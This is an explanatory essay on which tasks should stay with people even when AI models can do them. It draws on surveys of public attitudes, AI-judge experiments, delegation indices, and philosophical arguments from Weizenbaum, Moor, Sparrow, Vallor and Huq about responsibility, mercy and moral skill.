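# Which tasks should stay with people even when AI models can do them

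## What does it mean to say a task should not be automated although a model can do it?

Deciding which tasks to automate is an old problem for engineers, lawyers and philosophers. Language models have widened it because they now perform many tasks of judgement that earlier machines could not attempt. Human factors engineers, who design the work that people share with machines, use a different method for deciding than philosophers of automation, regulators of medical software or drafters of AI laws. But each group has to distinguish whether a machine can do a task well from whether people should give it the task.

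When a legal dispute touches more than one state or country, a judge must first decide whose law governs it, using rules known as choice of law. Eric Posner, a law professor at the University of Chicago, and several collaborators gave such a problem to human judges and language models. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. The models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, an account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026. Posner still wants human judges, especially when the arguments are evenly balanced: "I want a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it."

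Many Americans share the reluctance. Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard Business School measured how morally repugnant US adults find the use of AI in each of 940 occupations, on a scale from 1 to 7. Administrative law judges and hearing officers scored 5.62, about level with marriage and family therapists, while file clerks scored 2.17, according to *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post on the study. In Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society*, 47% of US adults oppose any role for AI in selecting jurors and 33% would accept one.

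People disagree about what counts as doing a judge's work well. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. Versions of the appeal differed in how sympathetic the defendant looked and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions and sympathy did not, whereas sympathy had a marginal effect on the human judges. Posner points out that law students also apply rules rigidly, and doubts that anyone would want them as judges. The model will score higher than the judges on a test of rule-following, but it might not on a test of justice.

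### Why the judgement is about tasks

A task, here, is a unit of work with an input, an outcome and someone answerable for it, such as deciding which law governs a claim or renewing a prescription. Automation means having a machine do a task, or a step of it, without a person doing it too. Capability is how well a model performs the task under test conditions. An appropriateness judgement is a decision on whether to automate the task, weighing capability alongside everything else that matters.

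Whole jobs are too broad for this judgement, because each contains many different tasks. A judge schedules hearings, reads filings, looks up what words mean and rules on cases. One US appellate judge asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counts as "landscaping" under an insurance policy, disclosed this, and did not delegate the ruling. A single decision on automating "judging" would have to approve or forbid all of these tasks. *The Delegation Divide* (Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño, 2026) recounts that estimates of automation risk for whole occupations fall substantially once researchers account for the different tasks within each one. Workers also distinguish between the tasks in their own jobs. In *Future of Work with AI Agents* (2025), an audit of tasks across the US workforce, the people who do the tasks favoured automating 46.1% of them, even after the survey had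 prompted them to think about job loss and reduced enjoyment.

Models are also the wrong unit, because the same model can do very different tasks. Approving a model to rebook flights is little evidence that it should adjust a patient's blood-pressure medication. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that mix people and AI systems, rates a system as "unproven" on any type of task it has never performed, whatever its general abilities. The system can earn a better rating only from its record on that type of task under closer supervision.

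### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

People can also hand a task over to a model to varying degrees. Suppose a buyer and a supplier have a dispute over a late delivery, and their contract requires private arbitration.

With a human in the loop, a model reads the file and drafts an award, but nothing binds the parties until an arbitrator signs. With a human on the loop, the model issues awards by itself while an arbitrator watches and can stop one that looks wrong. With a human out of the loop, the award binds the parties without anyone reviewing it first. A vendor already offers something close to this last arrangement. Gandall, Kieffaber and McLaren (2025), who sell Arbitrus, describe it in *We Built Judge.ai. And You Should Buy It* as a machine that automates all dispute resolution. They claim that it performs as well as human arbitrators and cuts the cost of a case from $100,000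 to $10,000.

The labels record a person's place in the process but not what the person does there. An arbitrator who signs two hundred drafts a day without opening a file is only nominally in the loop. Meaningful human involvement requires a reviewer with the information, time, skill and authority to change the outcome. A decision that takes effect without such a reviewer is fully automated, and that includes the awards this arbitrator signs unread.

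People usually want to hand over part of a task rather than all or none of it. In *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026) surveyed 289 US adults on 45 everyday and work tasks. The main question was how much of a task they would want an AI system to do if it could do the task completely. Only 15.0% of answers were "the entire amount" and 16.0% were "none". "None" was most common for mental health and emotional support (31.8%) and among the least common for travel (10.4%). One respondent wanted an agent to find appointment times but ask before confirming any, which would keep a human in the loop. Another was content for an agent to cancel a subscription unsupervised and show proof afterwards.

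Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want AI to do the work and a person to keep the final say. Their own coding of the written answers gives this conclusion less support than it might seem. Among respondents open to some automation, two thirds of the answers asked for help or collaboration, but only 8.8% explicitly reserved review, approval or a veto. The sample also leaned towards enthusiasts, since every respondent had used AI and 61.9% felt positive about it.

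### Three kinds of reason for keeping a person

People who agree that a task should stay with a person may disagree about why, and their reasons determine whether a better model would change their minds.

A performance reason for keeping a task with people is that the machine makes too many errors compared with whoever would otherwise do the work. Better models remove such reasons, and in the choice-of-law experiment the machine already made fewer errors. Much public resistance appears to be based on performance. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace* reports that support for automation rose from 30% of occupations to 58% when Friis and Riley asked respondents to imagine an AI that outperforms people at lower cost.

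A consequence reason concerns what happens when an error does occur: it may be very costly, or hard to notice, or impossible to undo. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) lists features of a task that bear on this. One is whether the delegator can check the output, as with a mathematical proof, which makes it safe to use a worker nobody trusts. Another is whether the effects of the work are reversible. AI laws that list high-risk uses, most of which stay legal, lean on reasons of this kind. *HAIF* turns similar features into default levels of autonomy, where a higher tier leaves the machine more to itself:

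| The task and the system's record on it | Low cost of error | Medium cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well defined, easy to check, mature capability | Tier 4 | Tier 3 | Tier 2 |
| Well defined, easy to check, established capability | Tier 3 | Tier 2 | Tier 2 |
| Partly defined, checkable with effort, established capability | Tier 2 | Tier 2 | Tier 1 |
| Poorly defined or hard to check | Tier 1 | Tier 1 | AI-restricted |

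The tiers in the table are design defaults, not measurements. In the top row, capability stays at its maximum, but autonomy still falls by two tiers as errors become more serious. The bottom row does not include capability, because a good record is hard to establish when nobody can tell whether the output is right.

Some reasons for keeping a task with people concern the harm a model's errors could do. Better models weaken these reasons but do not necessarily remove them. Expected harm is the error rate multiplied by the average harm per error, so a model that errs a tenth as often can be expected to do a tenth of the harm, provided its errors are no worse. But lower error rates are harder to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that a system errs less than once in 10,000 cases, a tester needs about 30,000 representative cases in a row without an error, and must be able to recognise an error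 in any of them. If a task's mistakes surface years later, or never, that evidence may not exist when someone has to decide whether to automate it.

An objection of principle to automating a task is one that would hold even if the machine made no errors. Posner's coin is a clear example. If a dispute really could go either way, the model cannot get it wrong, so the objection is that there would be no one to argue with afterwards. This is close to what lawyers call contestability, the ability of an affected person to challenge a decision and have it reconsidered. Posner also objects that a model's stated reasons may not be what actually produced its decision, but this is not an objection of principle, because better models or better inspection tools might one day answer it.

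Friis and Riley found that the public puts 12% of occupations off-limits however good the AI becomes, with clergy (5.91) and childcare workers (5.86) scoring highest on the repugnance scale. This is evidence that many people object on principle, although some respondents may not have believed in the superior AI they were asked to imagine. It is not evidence that the objections are sound. If the public would automate 58% of occupations and rules out 12%, there are about 30% that people did not support automating even with a better and cheaper machine, yet did not find repugnant to automate. Worries about consequences could explain part of that middle group, but the survey cannot be used to test this because it sorts resistance only into performance and principle.

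In *What Makes AI Applications Acceptable or Unacceptable?* (2025), a study of 100 uses of AI, five perceived qualities account for over 90% of the variation in how acceptable people find a use: risk, benefit, dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability. A better model lowers the risk and raises the benefit but does little about the other three. Some of the uses are also described as having no person involved, including hiring decisions and the grading of student work "without human review".

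Some reasons fit none of the three kinds well. *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), an early framework for deciding what to delegate, includes a person's motivation for doing a task along with the task's difficulty, its risk and trust in the machine. Someone who likes to cook has a reason to keep cooking that has nothing to do with error or wrongdoing. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, respondents who feared that automation would make life less fulfilling wanted somewhat less automation, but trust in the agent was a far stronger predictor of how much automation respondents wanted.

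### How much work can agents do, and how much can people hand over?

The widest attempt to measure the distance between helping with a task and taking it over is the Agent Delegability Index, which Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño published in October 2026. It covers 18,796 task descriptions from O\*NET, a US government database of occupations, and places each on one of four levels:

- L0, no meaningful role: an agent cannot do or noticeably speed up any substantial part of the task.
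- L1, augmentation: a person does the task with step-by-step help.
- L2, partial delegation: an agent carries out substantial steps from start to finish, but a person still has to do some essential part of the task, or check and fix the result before anyone relies on it.
- L3, full delegation: an agent completes everything to the standard of a competent worker, and the person only assigns the task and accepts the result.

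Four barriers, recorded beside the level, may keep a task from being automated. The physical barrier applies when the task needs a body. The accountability barrier applies when law, licence or liability requires a person to do the task or sign for it. The trust barrier applies when the task depends on in-person trust, care or persuasion. The access barrier applies when an agent would not normally reach the systems, data or places involved.

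Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño weighted the tasks by importance and frequency, and then by employment in 146 countries. They estimate that 35.2% of task time in world employment is at least partly delegable and 2.5% is fully delegable. In nearly all of that 35.2%, then, an agent can do a great deal of the work but a person must still do something essential. Fully delegable tasks are concentrated in clerical work such as proof-reading and data entry, and full delegation is most likely for tasks that take a person about twelve minutes. Longer tasks tend to contain at least one step of judgement, coordination or sign-off, and one such step keeps the whole task at L2.

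Two Anthropic language models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5, rated every task, and the lower level counted when they disagreed. The results depend considerably on the choice of rater and the wording of the prompt. The world figure is 35.3% with Sonnet alone and 51.4% with Haiku alone. On a sample of 1,500 tasks, Sonnet put 37.6% at L2 or above under a neutral prompt and 56.8% under one that described Sonnet as a coding agent with tools. The order of magnitude of the gap between partial and full delegation is therefore more believable than the exact percentages.

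It is less clear what the gap consists of. The models were instructed to rate technical feasibility, regardless of what employers do or what the law allows, and to record legal requirements separately as the accountability barrier. A task could therefore be rated L3 and also be flagged for accountability. Yet Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño illustrate the index with a radiology report, which they keep at L1 or L2 because a licensed radiologist must read the images and sign, so a legal rule lowers a rating that was meant to exclude legal requirements.

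The models never saw the radiology example, so their ratings may be less ambiguous than the example. But the definition of L2 has the same ambiguity, since a person may "have to" review the work because the agent is unreliable or because a licensing board requires it. Human raters, who did not see the models' answers, put 50 of 300 tasks at L3, and the models put 42 of those 50 at L2. The disagreement was almost entirely about whether finished work still needs a human check. Part of the gap between 35.2% and 2.5% may therefore reflect existing rules about who must answer for the work, and the 2.5% is not a pure measure of capability.

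The barriers are a better guide than the headline to which tasks better technology would release. A robot body removes a physical barrier, and a login removes an access barrier. A more capable model does not by itself remove a signature requirement or a patient's wish to hear bad news from a person. The accountability flag covers 44.8% of professionals' task weight and 10.8% of clerical workers', and the trust flag covers 50.2% and 18.0%. Neither flag settles whether a task should stay with a person, because a signature rule can be obsolete and people can have good reason to keep a task with no flags. Espinal Maya and Jiménez Londoño warn that trust or care may be "the point of the job", even though an index like theirs can make it look like an obstacle that technology will eventually remove.

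## Are there tasks it would be wrong to give to a machine that did them perfectly?

If a machine made no errors at a task, the only objections left to giving it the task would be those of principle and those about harm from the handover itself. Philosophers and lawyers have proposed several objections of principle since the 1970s. Imagining an error-free machine helps sort them, because some turn out to depend on the machine making errors.

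It is clearer what doing a task perfectly would mean for some tasks than for others. Moor (1979), in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, separates decisions under clear standards, such as which horse to back in a race, from decisions under fuzzy standards, such as what grade a student deserves. A horse wins or loses, so a bettor who always picks winners has no need to justify the picks. Nobody can count a professor's correct and incorrect grades that way, so a critic has to examine the professor's reasons for each one. Perfect grading or sentencing is therefore a weaker standard than perfect betting, and means at most that no competent critic could fault the machine's reasons.

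### Does the decider have to share human concerns?

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote the program ELIZA in the 1960s. In one of its modes, DOCTOR, it answered a user's statements with follow-up questions, much as a psychiatrist might. Some of Weizenbaum's colleagues asked for privacy so that they could confide in it, and psychiatrists began suggesting such programs for real patients, according to Front Porch Republic's *When Humans Prefer a Machine* (2025). This alarmed Weizenbaum, whose book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argues that people ought not to give computers certain tasks even if computers can do them. The argument about judges and psychiatrists goes roughly like this:

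1. A machine acquires its knowledge through a history unlike any human being's, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns.
2. Judging a person or treating a troubled mind requires someone who shares those concerns.
3. So people ought not to give these tasks to a machine, even if its decisions would be correct.

Weizenbaum's objection to giving machines certain tasks does not depend on their being unintelligent. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, Weizenbaum (1976) repeats that he can see no bound on how intelligent a computer could in principle become. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he also grants that a computer might sometimes judge a case correctly, but holds that it would inevitably do so "on bases no human being should be willing to accept". According to Just Tech's article of the same title, he reserves "choosing" for what people do when they draw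 on judgement and emotion, and treats "deciding" as a calculation that someone could program.

Weizenbaum's argument is therefore meant to apply even to a machine that gets everything right, and it depends on whether these tasks really require shared concerns. Moor replies that Weizenbaum has confused being an outsider with being incompetent. A doctor from abroad may treat a community's illnesses better than anyone who grew up there, and a computer that cannot get an infection may still be very good at choosing antibiotics. Moor also points out that "bases" could mean either the machine's internal workings or the reasons it would give for a decision. If it means the reasons, a machine might one day give outstanding ones, from detailed precedents to a superb theory of justice. The ambiguity matters more with language models because, as Posner objects, the reasons a model states may not be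 what produced its decision.

Weizenbaum made a different argument against machine therapy in reply to John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence. McCarthy had reviewed Weizenbaum's book harshly and could not see what was wrong with machine therapy if it cured people. Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and that one has to ask what harm comes with the cure. He feared that patients treated by a computer would come to see themselves as mere objects, and that the practice would spread an image of human beings that would ruin human culture.

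Researchers could test that prediction by following patients. But a perfect machine therapist would not have this effect, because therapy that left people believing they were objects would have failed. Weizenbaum could not see how a machine therapist could cure anyone in the full sense of the word, so he was doubting that a perfect one could exist. If one did, the only damage left to fear would be to everyone else's idea of what a person is.

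Weizenbaum's ban extended to any computer system that substitutes for "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". Bruce Buchanan, who helped to build early medical AI systems, quotes the phrase in a critical 1976 review that akito-fujita (2023) has reposted. Buchanan complains that Weizenbaum finds no benefit large enough to justify such systems. The complaint is fair for therapy as a whole, because a patient with severe depression may care far more about recovering than about who or what helps them recover. It is less convincing for love and respect. Someone who wants a friend to visit them in hospital wants the friend to have chosen to come, so a machine that said everything the friend would say still wouldn't give them the visit they wanted. When a person's attention is part of what the recipient wants, a machine may be unable to do the task perfectly.

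### Who sets the goals?

Moor reaches a much more permissive conclusion: computers could in principle make any decision except what people's basic goals and values, and the priorities among them, should be. He argues that a computer's competence at a task is an empirical question, and that people should use a competent computer if doing so serves their goals and values better than the alternatives. He makes the exception because there is nothing further against which anyone could test the basic goals and values themselves.

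Moor rejects three wider restrictions. The first is that computers should never make decisions that people want to make. Moor answers that if a machine's diagnoses would save many lives, that outweighs the satisfaction people get from making diagnoses themselves. The second is that computers should never make decisions that people make more competently. Moor replies that some work is so dull or dangerous that it is better to spare people from it, even if computers do it somewhat less well. The third and most tempting is that people should always be able to override the machine. Moor imagines computer-driven cars that greatly reduce road deaths, but whose accident rate soars when passengers override them. In that case there would be a moral argument for removing the override.

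A perfect machine could therefore do almost everything. Moor thought the one exception was small, because people rarely change their basic values. Deborah Johnson disagrees in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'* (2025), arguing that nobody can separate values from computer decision making.

Bail decisions show why their disagreement matters. A system might estimate, as accurately as possible, how likely each defendant is to commit a crime if released. It would still need a threshold above which it recommends detention. A lower threshold prevents more crimes but jails more people who would have done nothing. Choosing the threshold means ranking liberty against safety, and Moor's exception covers priorities among basic values. Nearly every system that sorts people involves a choice like this, so the exception is much larger than Moor supposed.

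But someone has to set the threshold only once for thousands of cases. Even on the wide reading, the argument reserves policymaking for people, and machines may apply the policy. Moor gives an example of how the two can be confused. A company spokesman announces that a computer has decided on a 20% layoff, when the computer has only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority. People decided both to lay off a fifth of the staff and to select them by seniority.

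### Who answers for a machine that is never wrong?

As early as 1972, Weizenbaum worried that no human being was any longer responsible for a machine's output. *The Limits of Computation* connects his remark with the difficulty of contesting a computer's decision. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict roughly how it will behave. Machines that learn while in use come to behave in ways that neither the maker nor the operator can predict. He concluded that nobody can fairly be held responsible for some of what these machines do.

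Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007):

1. Killing in war is permissible only if someone can justly answer for the deaths.
2. Nobody can justly answer for deaths that an autonomous weapon chooses to cause. Its programmer and its commander do not control the choice, and punishing the machine would be meaningless.
3. So it is wrong to use such weapons, whatever military advantage they bring.

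Sparrow's main example is a weapon that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered. An error-free weapon would never do this, and since responsibility gaps usually arise when a machine does something wrong, most of the alarming cases would disappear. But Sparrow's first premise also covers lawful deaths. Families would still ask why a weapon had killed their relatives, even if it killed only legitimate targets, and an error-free benefits system would still refuse people money they had counted on. Nobody would deserve blame in these cases, but the people affected could reasonably want someone to explain the decision and take responsibility for it.

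The best-known reply comes from Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They argue that people can keep meaningful control of a machine without approving its individual actions, provided it meets two conditions:

- Tracking: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts of its situation.
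- Tracing: at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands what it can do and appreciates their own moral responsibility for its effects.

A machine that made no errors would meet the tracking condition almost by definition, but it could still fail the tracing condition. If a government department bought a flawless system that none of its officials understood, nobody there could answer for it. The department could fix this by appointing and training someone, so the condition limits how the department hands over the task but does not forbid it. Human decision-makers do not always meet the condition either, since juries in many countries convict people without giving reasons.

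Moor argued that because people cannot sue a computer, they have a continuing duty to ask what it is competent to do and why it is better to use it than a person. He warned that economic pressure gives them an incentive to stop asking. A machine with a perfect record would presumably strengthen that incentive, because the questions would come to seem pointless.

### Deciding for the right reasons

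Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser looked for an objection to autonomous weapons that does not depend on how well the weapons perform. In *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons* (2015) they first argue that no list of rules can capture moral judgement, so machines cannot replicate it. The error-free machine sets this argument aside, because it assumes that the machine's choices are at least as good as a person's. They then grant that assumption and argue as follows:

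1. In a grave moral choice, such as whether to kill someone, it matters that whoever makes the choice acts for the right reasons.
2. A machine cannot act for moral reasons.
3. So a machine's decision to kill is morally deficient in at least one respect, even if it selects exactly the targets that an ideal soldier would.

To support the first premise, they describe a racist who longs to kill members of a particular ethnic group and enlists when his country fights a just war against them. He obeys every order and every law of war. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him to fight, even though he acts just as a well-motivated soldier would.

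The example may show less than it seems to, because the racist has terrible reasons and the machine has none. Guided missiles have no reasons either, and few people object to them for that, because the reasons that matter belong to whoever fires them. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser can reply that a missile does not select its own targets. But then it is unclear why a commander's good reasons for sending an autonomous weapon should matter so little, particularly if the commander knows that it will choose its targets well.

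The phrase "in at least one respect" also limits their conclusion. A frightened and exhausted soldier with excellent motives will sometimes shoot a civilian whom the perfect machine would have spared. The civilian's death is a far greater moral loss than the machine's lack of motives, so the objection can be sound and still be outweighed.

The argument about weapons is also hard to confine to war. A driverless car that must hit one of two people makes a grave choice for no moral reason, as does a system that allocates donated organs. Anyone who accepts the argument for weapons should accept some version of it here, or explain why reasons matter less when nobody intends to kill. The argument does not apply to tasks that involve no grave moral choice, such as translating a contract or renewing a routine prescription.

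### Judges who could stand in the dock

A common defence of human judgement is that people catch disastrous errors that machines miss. Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, expect this defence to "wear thin as technology evolves" and offer one based on equality between citizens:

1. In a democracy, people who make decisions about others should be vulnerable to such decisions in turn, so that the two sides could in some meaningful sense swap roles.
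2. A machine judge or juror is not vulnerable in this way, because nobody can put it on trial.
3. So some judgements should stay with people, even if machines become better at them in every measurable way.

Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's central case is the criminal jury. Jurors know they could one day be defendants, and Brennan-Marquez and Henderson think this makes a verdict something citizens impose on themselves rather than something imposed from above. They add that the legal system will be ready for robot jurors once it also tries robots as defendants.

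Existing courts fit the ideal of role-reversibility unevenly. An immigration judge who is a citizen by birth deports people but will never face deportation. Most democracies have long tolerated such courts, which suggests either that role-reversibility is one good among several or that even a quite remote possibility of trading roles satisfies it, though one could instead conclude that the courts are defective.

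Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, objects more fundamentally that role-reversibility is a formal ideal, valuable for the substantive ends it serves. A court with human judges may achieve those ends only if the judges are themselves vulnerable to judgement, but a court with AI judges might achieve them by other means. For example, if the purpose is to stop judges from imposing punishments they would never have to bear, citizens who could be punished might set limits that the AI judges could not exceed.

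Henderson and Brennan-Marquez (2023) argue in *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* that role-reversibility makes mercy easier, and that mercy is impossible to automate even in principle.

A machine could be trained to shorten prison sentences exactly as a merciful judge would, but the decision would not come from a person who was entitled to punish and chose not to. If mercy consists in that choice, the machine is applying a lenient policy and nobody has shown mercy. Assuming that the machine makes no errors doesn't change this, because a merciful sentence departs from what the rules strictly warrant. In Posner and Saran's war-crimes experiment, sympathy for the defendant did not affect GPT-4o's decisions. Whether that was good performance or a failure depends on whether mercy belongs in the task.

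Leaving room for mercy has a serious drawback. The discretion that lets a judge spare one defendant also lets the judge spare those who resemble the judge's own children and punish the rest in full. A defendant might well prefer a fair machine to a judge who might show mercy.

### Is there a general right to a human decision?

Aziz Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, doubts that any argument of this sort supports a general right to a human decision. According to The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Huq's article *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020) considers four possible justifications for such a right and finds each inadequate. The first is that people might be more accurate. The second is that those affected might have an interest in taking part and being given reasons. The third is that machine decisions by the state might be poorly reasoned or treat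 individuals as mere members of a group. The fourth is that the machine might harm third parties.

An error-free machine removes the concern about accuracy and weakens the other concerns too. A person can submit facts to a machine and receive reasons from it, while human officials often give people little opportunity for either. Human judges also generalise from the type of case, sometimes using fewer details than a machine could. Huq proposes replacing the right to a human decision with a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. For example, if a well-calibrated risk score gives a group of people a 20% risk of missing a court date, about 20% of them will miss it.

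Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* notes that letting people appeal individually to human reviewers could increase the number of errors. If the students who object to their grades mostly have wealthy parents, and their low grades were right, fallible reviewers might still raise some of them. If the machine made no errors at all, every successful appeal would introduce one. Appeals would then be worth allowing only because they let people be heard, or because nobody could be certain that the machine was perfect. With real machines, that uncertainty is an excellent reason to allow appeals.

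Huq argues against a general right to a human decision, and that argument can succeed even if some particular tasks should stay with people. Someone can reject the right for parking fines and keep it for criminal trials. Governments have been less sceptical than Huq. *The right to human decision*, a 2026 paper, lists the African Union, China, the European Union and the United States among those that have endorsed some form of the right for important decisions.

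### What happens to the people who hand the task over?

All of these arguments concern the machine or the person it decides about. Shannon Vallor, a philosopher of technology, is concerned with everyone who used to do the work. Her argument in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015) can be put like this:

1. Good moral judgement depends on skills that people acquire and keep through practice.
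2. Some tasks, such as caring for the sick or deciding when to use force, provide much of that practice.
3. Handing these tasks to machines on a large scale takes the practice away.
4. So it will leave people worse at moral judgement, including in the parts of life that no machine has taken over.

This argument is stronger if the machine is perfect. Stepping in for a clumsy care robot many times a day would keep people in practice, but a flawless one would never need their help. Whether skills decay this way is an empirical question, and the losses measured so far are mostly in technical skills. Vallor also allows that technology could have the opposite effect. For instance, a robot that did the lifting and washing might leave an exhausted carer with the patience to be kind.

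Keeping a human nurse at the bedside to maintain the nurse's compassion is also morally difficult if a machine would nurse the patient better, because it uses the patient for the nurse's training. Hospitals already accept some of this when they let junior doctors practise on real patients, but they can argue that future patients need those doctors. If the machine is perfect, future patients will not need human nurses. Society might still need people's moral judgement to set goals and priorities for machines, as Moor's exception suggests. People doing that have to be good at weighing liberty against safety, or one patient's need against another's, and they may not stay good at it if they never deal with a real case.

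This argument is about how much care and judgement people hand over to machines in total. A family that buys a care robot does no detectable damage to anyone's moral skill, so forbidding the purchase would be hard to justify. The argument better supports having people keep doing some share of this work, much as airlines have pilots fly some landings manually.

### What would it cost to refuse?

Giving a task to people when a machine would do it better harms those the machine would have helped. When the machine is perfect, that harm equals all the harm caused by human errors. If doctors miss a treatable disease in 2% of 10,000 patients and the machine would miss none, keeping diagnosis with doctors leaves 200 patients untreated.

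Woods argues in *Robophobia* that people routinely accept losses like this by preferring humans to better-performing robots on roads and in courts, hospitals and armies. People who make decisions are often tired, biased or inconsistent, and the judges in Posner's choice-of-law experiment sometimes got the facts or the law wrong. Solove and Matsumi (2023) warn in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* against concluding that a machine must therefore be an improvement, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. This is a good warning about actual systems, but it doesn't apply to a machine that is stipulated to handle those considerations correctly, unless doing so requires being a person. That possibility returns us to the earlier discussion of Weizenbaum and mercy.

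| Objection | What is left if the machine makes no errors | Tasks it would then keep with people |
|---|---|---|
| The machine does not share human concerns | Holds where a person's attention is part of what the recipient wants | Friendship, comfort, pastoral care, some of therapy |
| Only people may set basic values | Holds in full | Setting goals, priorities and thresholds |
| Nobody is responsible | Blame disappears, the need for an explanation remains | None outright, but someone must answer for serious harms |
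| The machine cannot act for the right reasons | Holds, but large benefits outweigh it | Decisions to kill, perhaps other grave choices |
| Judge and judged cannot swap roles | Holds if mercy or equality requires a human judge | Criminal guilt and punishment |
| General right to a human decision | Mostly fails | None as a class |
| People lose moral skill | Becomes stronger | A share of care and judgement, no particular task |

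Refusing to give a task to a machine does the least harm when the task has no clear standard of correctness. Nobody can count the errors people make in comforting a friend or showing mercy, and a bail threshold has no clearly correct value that a machine could supply. Refusal does the most harm when a task has a clear standard but there is also a serious objection of principle to handing it over, as in a criminal trial. If a jury convicts an innocent defendant whom the perfect machine would have acquitted, the defendant spends years in prison for the sake of role-reversibility.

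Splitting the task reduces that harm. A court could give the machine the power to block wrongful convictions and leave jurors free to acquit. Everyone the state punished would still have been judged by people who could be in their place, and no innocent person would go to prison. Guilty people the jury acquitted would still go free, which matters to their victims, but criminal law has long treated that as a lesser error than convicting the innocent.

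### Which work does the public want to keep?

Surveys of how people want to divide tasks with AI largely began with Lubars and Tan's *Ask Not What AI Can Do, But What AI Should Do* (2019), which covered 100 tasks and found little support for full automation. Friis and Riley have since come closest to testing how the public would react to a machine that did a task perfectly. In their survey of 2,357 US adults, reported in October 2025, support for automation rose from 30% of the 940 occupations to 58% when respondents imagined a better and cheaper AI.

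According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, people continued to object to AI in occupations that involve caregiving, emotional labour, public speaking and spiritual leadership. Friis and Riley also identify "moral friction zones", occupations such as school psychologist and fraud examiner where AI is capable but people reject it. People would accept automation of cashiers' and conveyor operators' work, but the technology cannot yet fully do it.

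The overall pattern is more trustworthy than the score of any one occupation. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* reports 23,570 ratings, about 25 per occupation, so small differences in rank mean little. The survey also covered whole occupations rather than individual tasks, so it doesn't show whether respondents who find a robot priest repugnant would also object to a model keeping the parish accounts.

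*Future of Work with AI Agents* goes down to the level of tasks. Its database, WORKBank, combines the views of 1,500 workers on 844 tasks from their own occupations with ratings by 52 AI experts of what agents could do in early 2025. Workers and experts also placed each task on a five-level Human Agency Scale:

- H1: the agent handles the task entirely on its own.
- H2: the agent needs minimal human input.
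- H3: the agent and the person are equal partners and do better together than either would alone.
- H4: the agent needs human input to complete the task successfully.
- H5: the agent cannot function without continuous human involvement.

Workers wanted more human involvement than experts considered necessary on 47.5% of the tasks, and the two groups agreed on 26.9%. In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers most often wanted an equal partnership with AI. Only editors mostly chose H5, the highest level of human involvement.

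WORKBank also sorts tasks by how much workers want them automated and how capable the experts think agents are of doing them. Tasks that rate high on capability and low on desire fall into the "red light" zone, where the researchers advise caution because deployment may meet resistance or have wider social costs. Desire and capability were almost unrelated (a correlation of 0.17, where 1 would be a perfect match), so an agent's ability to do a task is a poor guide to whether the people who do it want to hand it over. The experts' ratings are now out of date. Tasks have probably moved from low to high capability since, which would have enlarged the red-light zone if workers' wishes stayed the same.

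Workers wanted less automation of tasks they enjoyed and of tasks where they feared for their jobs, so the red-light zone should not be read as a list of principled objections. When asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28.0% expressed some fear or negative feeling, and 16.3% of those, or fewer than one in twenty of all workers asked, mentioned the absence of human qualities in AI. Distrust of AI's accuracy or reliability was nearly three times as common. Workers also used the Human Agency Scale to rate how much collaboration a task would need to be done "effectively", so a worker who chose H5 was predicting what would work and may have had no view about what would be right.

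Wheeler and colleagues asked people to assume that the AI could do the whole task, but trust in the agent was still the strongest predictor of how much they wanted to hand over. A one-point rise in trust went with a 0.47-point rise in desired automation, on five-point scales, while a one-point rise in worry about a less fulfilling life went with a 0.08-point fall. Some respondents probably either did not accept the assumption or trusted the agent's ability but were unsure whose interests it would serve.

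With the other factors held constant, a task's effect on the well-being of people the respondent cared about made no detectable difference. That is a little surprising if people hold on to tasks out of moral concern. But the analysis also adjusted for the area of life, so it would miss an objection to automating emotional support as a whole. Respondents trusted AI agents least in that area and were most likely to refuse automation there altogether.

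### Is a preference evidence that automation is wrong?

The wishes of the person a task is done for matter in themselves. If a patient wants a human being to tell them their diagnosis, the clinic has a reason to have someone do so, and the patient does not need to explain why. This is a reason to offer a choice, but it does not justify withholding the machine from another patient, who may prefer to read the diagnosis at home and ask the machine questions all night.

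How well a preference against automating a task shows that automating it is wrong for everybody depends on what produced the preference. A worker's enjoyment of a task and fear of losing a job are real interests that an employer should weigh, but they do not show that the work is worse for the customer when a machine does it. Unfamiliarity may also produce resistance. In the study by Wheeler and colleagues, people who had already used AI for a task wanted more of it automated, although they may have used AI because they were already keener on automation. Friis and Riley compare resistance to AI with resistance to genetically modified food, which many people find repugnant even though rejecting it would mean giving up its benefits.

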